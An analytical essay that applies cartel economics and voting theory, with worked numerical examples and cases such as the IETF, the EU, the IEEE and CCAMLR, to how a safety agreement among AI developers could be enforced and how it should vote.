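
Before the Second World War, many international cartels were legal outside the United States, but their members didn't expect courts to enforce the contracts. In four samples of international cartels, most of them from that period, the average duration ranges from 3.7 to 7.3 years, no longer than the 5.4 and 7.5 years in two samples of cartels prosecuted in the United States. Japanese export cartels, which had their government's active support, lasted 10 years on average. The studies measure duration differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an antitrust waiver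 alone might do less to prolong a safety agreement than active government support would.

### How a safety agreement differs from a cartel

Like a firm that cuts its price, a developer that breaks a safety agreement may take customers from its rivals. But the firm loses its advantage once the others match its price, while a developer that secretly trains a better model may keep its lead and could use that model to develop the next one faster. If that lead decides the race, the other developers will have no later chance to punish it.

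Breaches are also harder to detect than in a price-fixing cartel. A price cut only works if customers know about it, and some of them will tell the firm's rivals. A hidden training run takes no customers from rivals until the developer releases the model, so the sales figures that many cartels rely on would not reveal it in time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a long enough delay before rivals notice a breach can make pacing impossible.

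The largest difference between cartels and AI developers favours the developers, because a safety agreement protects its own members from a catastrophe. Each member therefore has some reason to comply even if nobody would ever notice a breach. A cartel's high prices hurt its customers rather than its members, so a firm has no reason to comply except the profit it expects from the others' compliance.

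This can reverse the effect of group size. In the earlier example, a developer that shows restraint gives up 1, and every developer, itself included, gains 0.4. If one breach ends everybody's restraint for good, a developer that complies gains 0.4n − 1 in each period, while one that cheats gains 0.4(n − 1) once. Complying is the better choice if δ is at least 1.5/(n − 1), a threshold that falls as the group grows. The last column of the table assumes instead that each developer's restraint is worth 2.4 in total, divided equally among all developers.

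| Members | Weight on the future needed in a price cartel | Needed if restraint gives each developer 0.4 | Needed if developers divide a benefit of 2.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.35 |

In the third column, a larger group is easier to hold together because a developer that cheated would lose the restraint of more rivals. As with Olson's collective goods, this assumption probably suits protection from a catastrophe better than a fixed benefit does. But both columns leave out commercial rewards. If a developer that cheated in a group of six also won customers worth a single payment of 5, the required weight would rise from 0.30 to 0.80, close to that of a price cartel. A developer that doubted the danger would consider only its profits, much like a member of a cartel.

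The calculation also depends on a threat that developers might not carry out. A price war costs a cartel's members money, but an all-out AI race could endanger their lives, and ten developers might well tolerate one breach to avoid it. They could use the citric acid cartel's method instead. A developer that exceeded its computing allowance for capabilities research in one quarter would subtract the excess from its allowance for the next, and its rivals could keep to their limits in the meantime. This would work for small breaches that an auditor found quickly, but not for one that had already produced a decisive lead.

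## Does a veto block decisions or keep members in?

OPEC's members must agree unanimously to change output, yet Angola and the United Arab Emirates left because of their quotas. A member can use its veto to stop a new limit but not to remove an existing one. AI developers would probably have to revise their limits more often than oil producers do, because their models change within months. If each developer had a veto, any one of them could block every revision. Without vetoes, a developer that kept losing votes might leave.

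### The cost of agreeing and the cost of being overruled

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this trade-off in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they ask how many people a rational member would require to agree before a group can act. The answer depends on two costs. *External costs* are the harm a member expects from decisions others take against its wishes. They fall as the required number rises, and disappear under unanimity. *Decision-making costs* are the time and effort spent reaching agreement. They rise with the required number, and do so sharply near unanimity.

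The sharp rise comes from a change in how people bargain. If only four of six developers must agree and one demands too much, the others can turn to another developer. If all six must agree, nobody can be replaced, so each can gain by being stubborn.

The table uses invented costs, in millions of dollars, for one of six developers.

| Consents needed | Cost of being overruled | Cost of agreeing | Total | Total if being overruled costs ten times as much |
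| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 600 |
| 2 | 40 | 2 | 42 | 402 |
| 3 | 26 | 5 | 31 | 265 |
| 4 | 14 | 10 | 24 | 150 |
| 5 | 6 | 22 | 28 | 82 |
| 6 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The least burdensome rule requires four consents in the first case and all six in the second. Buchanan and Tullock likewise expected people to insist on near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their property, but to accept a lower threshold for ordinary public services. A developer might see a speed limit as a threat to its property and a common format for incident reports as an ordinary service.

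In *The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter of the book, Buchanan and Tullock argue that a rational person would always prefer unanimity if reaching agreement took no time or effort. They thought unanimity might be practical for small groups, which is encouraging for six developers. But they also counted the value of bargains that never happen as part of the burden of deciding. For AI developers, that burden includes the extra danger from continuing to race without an agreement. Each developer would count only the part of the danger that falls on itself, so the six might choose a higher threshold than the public would want.

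### What six developers would accept

In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) called the set of changes that everyone with a veto would prefer to the default the *winset*. Adding a veto player can shrink the winset or leave it unchanged, but can never enlarge it, because any change that seven players accept is also acceptable to any six of them.

Suppose six developers are choosing how long to test each new model before release. Their ideal periods are 1, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 weeks, and the default is no required testing. Each dislikes a period that is too long as much as one that is too short by the same amount, so each prefers any required period shorter than twice its ideal to the default. The limits are 2, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 weeks.

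If all six developers must agree, they can require up to 2 weeks of testing. If five must agree, they can require up to 8 weeks, and if four must agree, up to 12. The threshold also determines how much it matters who writes the proposal, if the others can only accept or reject it.

| Rule | The one-week developer writes the proposal | The 12-week developer writes the proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
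| All six must agree | 1 week | 2 weeks |
| Five of six | 1 week | 8 weeks |
| Four of six | 1 week | 12 weeks |

So a lower threshold makes stricter rules possible without guaranteeing them. It also gives much more power to whoever controls the agenda, and developers might fight over that control instead.

The number of vetoes matters less here than the preferences of the least willing developer. Under unanimity, a seventh developer with a veto and an ideal of five weeks would leave the limit at two weeks, but one with an ideal of half a week would cut it to one week.

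Tsebelis did not regard a small winset as good or bad in itself, because vetoes protect whatever the default is. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) made the same point with government budgets. Many veto players tend to preserve the level of deficit a country is used to, whether high, as in Italy, or low, as in Switzerland. If the six developers began with an eight-week rule that only a unanimous vote could change, the one-week developer could not shorten it.

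Suppose now that developers can leave the agreement, and that five of the six vote for just under eight weeks of testing. The one-week developer would rather have no required testing, so it leaves, and the others must compete with a rival that can release sooner. If each such rival makes membership less attractive by as much as moving the requirement one week further from a member's ideal, the four-week developer leaves too, but the other four stay. They complete about 32 company-weeks of testing per round of releases, compared with 12 if all six had agreed on two weeks.

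If each outsider instead counts for three weeks, every departure causes another until nobody is left. The majority can prevent this by demanding less than the voting rule allows. Under a four-week rule, the one-week developer would still leave, but the other five would stay and complete 20 company-weeks of testing. A majority rule can therefore do better than unanimity even when members are free to leave, if the majority knows roughly what the others will tolerate. Company-weeks are only a rough measure of safety, however.

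### Why an outvoted member might stay

*Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli 2003; final version published 2006) drops the assumption, made in most older models of voting, that the losing side obeys. In its model, a group repeatedly decides whether to take a joint action that works only if every member takes part. Each member privately learns whether the action would leave it better or worse off. The members vote, then each chooses whether to act, and no court or government can force it to.

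An example with six developers shows how this changes the best voting rule. Joint action gives each developer a benefit of 1, but imposes a burden of 0.4 on a supporter and 1.8 on an opponent. A supporter therefore gains 0.6 and an opponent loses 0.8. The group gains if at least four developers support the action, since four supporters gain 2.4 in total and two opponents lose 1.6. If somebody could enforce the result, the best rule would be to require four votes out of six.

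Without enforcement, an outvoted developer can save 0.8 by refusing to act. If refusing ends cooperation for good, the developer loses its gains from later decisions. Obeying the vote is worthwhile if 0.8 is no more than δ/(1 − δ) times the average gain per decision, where δ is again the weight a developer puts on the next decision compared with this one. The table assumes that each developer supports an action with probability 0.8, independently of the others.

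| Rule | Average gain per developer from each decision | Weight on the future needed for an outvoted developer to obey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four of six | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Five of six | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| All six | 0.16 | None |

Unanimity gives the developers less than half as much as the four-of-six rule, but it never requires any of them to act against its own interest. Unanimity is the best available rule if they put a weight of less than 0.71 on the future. Raising the threshold from four to five doesn't help. An outvoted developer would still save 0.8 by refusing, and it would have less to lose because the group would act less often. Maggi and Morelli found that, in general, a group should use either full unanimity or the majority rule that would be best with enforcement, rather than a threshold in between.

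The weight on the future depends partly on how often the group decides. The earlier example of a cartel in a market that might end implies a weight of 0.63 from one year to the next, which is too low for the four-of-six rule if the developers vote once a year. If they make equally important decisions every quarter, the weight from one vote to the next is 0.89, which is high enough. Developers in an AI agreement who meet often could therefore rely on majority votes even if they expect the race to end within a few years.

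Maggi and Morelli also found that majority rule is easier to sustain when members have similar preferences, even though unanimity works better then too. An outvoted member complies because it values future cooperation, and cooperation is worth more to members who usually want the same things. If the six developers' views depend on a shared alarm, as in the earlier example, the required weight falls slightly, from 0.71 to 0.69.

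High stakes have the opposite effect. At a weight of 0.8, future cooperation is worth about 1.3 to each developer, so an outvoted developer would accept a loss of 0.8 on testing methods but not a loss of 2 from a speed limit. For groups that place intermediate weight on the future, Maggi and Morelli recommend majority voting on low-stakes issues and unanimity on high-stakes ones. The group can also pay outvoted members to comply, which makes majority rule easier to sustain. But if members care too little about the future, the winners won't pay, and supporters are tempted to vote no to get paid.

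AI developers differ from the members in this model in three ways:

- The model assumes that joint action fails if anyone refuses to take part. When a smaller group can still achieve something, the counterpart of unanimity is that the members who vote yes go ahead without the rest. Maggi and Morelli assume that those who stay out then receive little or none of the benefit. AI developers that stayed out could still free ride.
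- Members choose the rule before they know which side of future disputes they will be on. Meta can already guess that it would be outvoted on common standards. Maggi and Morelli suspect that when members are unequal, it may be best to give vetoes only to the most powerful, who have the least to lose if the organisation breaks up. They did not work out this case, and among AI developers it would favour the leaders.
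- The group can punish a member by expelling it at little cost to the others. Expelling an AI developer would add another competitor to the race.

### Standards bodies that decide without everyone

Technical standards bodies are a useful comparison because their members include rival companies that are free to leave. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's standards, and its working groups decide by *rough consensus*. The IETF doesn't formally define the term, but it usually means the dominant view in the group, supported by well over 51 percent of active participants. The group's chair decides whether the group has reached it. A steering group then reviews the proposal, asks the whole organisation for comments and can send it back. No company has a veto, but a determined minority can delay a decision considerably.

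*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010; final version 2012) examines how this process performed as the internet became commercial. The private sector's share of participants rose from about 50 percent in 1993 to more than 80 percent by 2001. The average time to approval rose from 490 days for standards first submitted in 1993 to 1,002 days for those first submitted in 2001.

Approval may also have slowed because the technology became harder. Simcoe therefore compared standards with documents that go through the same process but carry no official endorsement, so companies have little reason to fight over them. Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the approval of a standard, relative to these documents. The 30-point rise during the 1990s would therefore have added about eight months. Other versions of the calculation gave 5.4 to 12.3 days per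 point.

This suggests that abolishing vetoes won't make decisions quick when the result is worth a lot of money, though it doesn't measure the effect of a veto, because the IETF used the same rule throughout. Proposals with academic or non-profit authors also took three to six months longer, perhaps because those authors had fewer concessions to offer. A developer with little to trade might also find it hard to win over its opponents.

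In Simcoe's model, the number of participants has no clear effect on delay. But wasteful delay disappears in a very large committee, because each member's proposal is too unlikely to win to be worth holding out for. Six AI developers are too few for this, because each would have a good chance of getting its way by waiting.

*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, by Farrell and Simcoe, models consensus among companies as a war of attrition, which ends when one side gives up. A neutral party that breaks deadlocks can improve the outcome even if it doesn't know which proposal is better. An auditor could do this for AI developers, but only if they agreed in advance to accept its choice.

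IETF participants accept defeat partly because a company that loses an argument over how computers should exchange data usually still gains by using the same method as everyone else. Developers that lost a vote on the format of incident reports would probably adopt the format for similar reasons. But a developer that lost a vote on a limit to development speed would gain by ignoring the limit.

The American National Standards Institute defines consensus, in a passage that Simcoe quotes, as more than a simple majority but not necessarily unanimity, and requires the group to consider every objection and try to resolve it. If the White House meant this when it asked developers for an industry consensus, no single company had a veto.

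The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, stopped requiring unanimity in the 1970s, according to Maggi and Morelli. A draft standard now normally needs two thirds of the votes from members taking part in the work, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. If only those members vote and none abstains, the second condition is stricter and requires 75 percent approval. Under that threshold, five of six developers would have to agree, so any two could block a decision.

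A 75 percent threshold kept a working group at the IEEE, the engineers' association behind the Wi-Fi standards, from agreeing on a standard for ultra-wideband, a fast short-range radio technology. Two alliances of companies, one led by Intel and the other by Motorola, backed rival designs (IEEE Spectrum's *Ultrawide gap on ultrawideband*). After three years, neither design had reached 75 percent (RCR Wireless News' *Plans for UWB standard end in acrimony* (2006)). On 19 January 2006, 94.7 percent of the voters agreed to disband the group. Microwave Journal's *UWB standardization collapses* described this as probably the group's only consensus in at least two years.

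In *withdrawal of the 802.15.3a PAR*, the committee's chair, Heile (2006), told IEEE staff that one alliance was willing to support a joint proposal, but the other was not and had enough votes to block it. The two sides then agreed to "duke it out in the market place". Intel's alliance had already turned to a European standards body, according to eWeek.

No single company in the IEEE group had a formal veto, but allies with just over a quarter of the votes could block a decision. Both alliances could also accept deadlock, since each thought it might win in the market. Heile added that it was probably too early to write a standard, so the deadlock may have done little harm. AI developers that expect to win the race have a similar reason to prefer deadlock, but for everyone else, failing to agree could be far more dangerous than having two incompatible radios.

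### Majority voting in the European Union

The European Union has used both vetoes and majority voting, and its history has evidence for both sides. In July 1965, when it was still a community of six countries, France, a large member, stopped attending the meetings where ministers made decisions, partly because majority voting was about to spread to more subjects. France returned in January 1966, after a compromise that gave governments something close to a veto. In practice, a government could now block a decision by claiming that a very important national interest was at stake.

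The Single European Act of 1987 extended majority voting to most of the laws needed for a common market. Jonathan Golub's 1999 study of European directives and Heiner Schulz and Thomas König's 2000 study of legislative proposals both found that laws passed faster when ministers could decide by a qualified majority, and more slowly when the European Parliament had a larger role. These studies are better evidence than a comparison of different organisations, because the same institutions used both rules. But the treaties that spread majority voting also gave the Parliament more power, so simply comparing average speed before and after each reform would mix the two effects.

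The EU now passes most laws if at least 15 of its 27 countries, representing at least 65 percent of its population, vote in favor. It still requires unanimity on foreign policy and the admission of new members. Maggi and Morelli cite this as an example of using unanimity for sensitive issues and majority voting for technical ones.

Majority voting works in the EU partly because EU law binds outvoted countries and the Court of Justice can fine them. Leaving is also slow and expensive. The United Kingdom took more than three and a half years to leave after its referendum, whereas a company could leave a voluntary AI agreement as soon as its notice period ended. The speed the EU gained from majority voting is therefore weak evidence that AI developers would gain much from it.

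### Marine reserves that two countries can stop

The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), which regulates fishing around Antarctica, decides by consensus, so any one of its 27 members can block a decision. According to *620 000 tonnes de krill pêchées, zéro nouvelle aire protégée en Antarctique* (2026), consensus was originally a way to keep every country that might fish there inside the common rules, but it gradually became a veto for opponents of new protection.

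In 2009 CCAMLR promised to create a network of marine reserves. Seventeen years later it has two, and members are considering five more proposals, as The Ritz Herald's *Antarctic Commission Ends Hobart Meeting Without New Marine Protected Areas* reports. The most recent reserve dates from 2016. In October 2026 China and Russia again blocked a plan by Argentina and Chile to protect 456,000 square kilometres near the Antarctic Peninsula, according to UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules*.

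After a decade of joining Russia in blocking Antarctic marine reserves, China proposed one of its own this year (Walters 2026, *China's Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name*). It also wants to redefine reserves so that they are limited in size and duration and could allow fishing. This may reflect a sincere view of conservation, but it also fits Buchanan and Tullock's account of bargaining near unanimity, in which a member can try to trade its consent for better terms.

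CCAMLR's limit on catching krill, a small crustacean that penguins and whales eat, is evidence that a veto keeps members in. Fleets may catch 620,000 tonnes a year in the main fishing area. They reached the limit early in both 2025 and 2026, and the season closed in August. Norway and China, which have the largest fleets, have stayed bound by the limit although both had a commercial reason to keep fishing. Norway proposed a higher limit this year but couldn't get every member's consent. The consensus rule that prevents new reserves therefore also protects the catch limit.

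It did not protect a related measure that spread the catch over several areas so that fleets would not concentrate where predators feed. That measure had an expiry date, and in 2024 the members failed to agree to renew it. The fleets then caught more of their quota in the richest areas. If a safety rule for AI developers expired every year, any one developer could end it by vetoing its renewal.

Nobody knows whether China or Russia would leave CCAMLR if a majority could create reserves. The International Whaling Commission gives some idea of what might happen, because it can change its catch limits by a three-quarters majority. In 1982 it voted to suspend commercial whaling. Norway formally objected, which exempted it from the ban, and later resumed hunting. Iceland left for ten years, and Japan left in 2019. But most other whaling countries stopped, and whalers now kill far fewer whales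 than before the vote. If the commission had required consensus, more members would have stayed inside the rules, but it probably wouldn't have passed the ban.

### Voting among companies that can leave

AI developers resemble the whaling countries more than members of the EU. But an AI developer that ignores a limit on the pace of development puts commercial pressure on all its rivals, whereas a country that keeps whaling doesn't force the others to resume. The case for a veto is therefore strongest for limits on pace and weakest for test methods and incident reports.

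The disadvantage of this division is that the most dangerous issues are decided by the slowest rule. Developers could reduce this problem by agreeing to a strict limit with no expiry date when they first sign, and requiring unanimity to loosen it. That would work only if enough of them were willing to accept that limit. They would also need a quick way to correct a badly chosen limit, perhaps by letting an auditor adjust technical details such as how to measure computing power.

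Unlike the countries in Maggi and Morelli's model, companies can sign a contract under which each pays a deposit and forfeits it if it defies a vote. In the example with six developers, if the deposit were worth 0.5, a developer would gain 0.3 by defying a vote, instead of 0.8. The four-of-six rule would then hold if developers put a weight of at least 0.47 on the future, rather than 0.71. Antitrust law would again make such a contract riskier for limits on pace than for testing standards.

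Comparing existing organisations can't show how much a veto helps because, like cartels, they choose their own rules. If groups whose members are likely to leave tend to adopt unanimity, as Maggi and Morelli's model implies, comparing groups with and without vetoes would make vetoes look worse at keeping members than they are. The same groups may also avoid difficult subjects, which would make vetoes look better.

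An experiment could avoid this by assigning the rules at random. Groups of six would repeatedly choose a testing period under unanimity, a five-of-six rule or a four-of-six rule, with ideal periods like those in the earlier example. In half the groups, members could leave after losing a vote and benefit from the restraint of those who stayed. The researchers would count the weeks of testing and the number of members left at the end. Comparing the rules only on weeks of testing would favour majority rule, while comparing them only on membership would favour unanimity, so the researchers should also calculate the remaining risk to the whole group. They could then vary how much of that risk comes from the least careful member, since a veto is most valuable when losing that member would add a lot of risk.

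SAFA could supply evidence from real companies if it published its votes. The most useful cases would be proposals that passed or failed by a single vote. If companies that narrowly lost rarely left or broke the new rule, majority voting would look safer than theory suggests. If they often did either, the next version of the agreement should give them a veto over the subjects involved, or require less of them.
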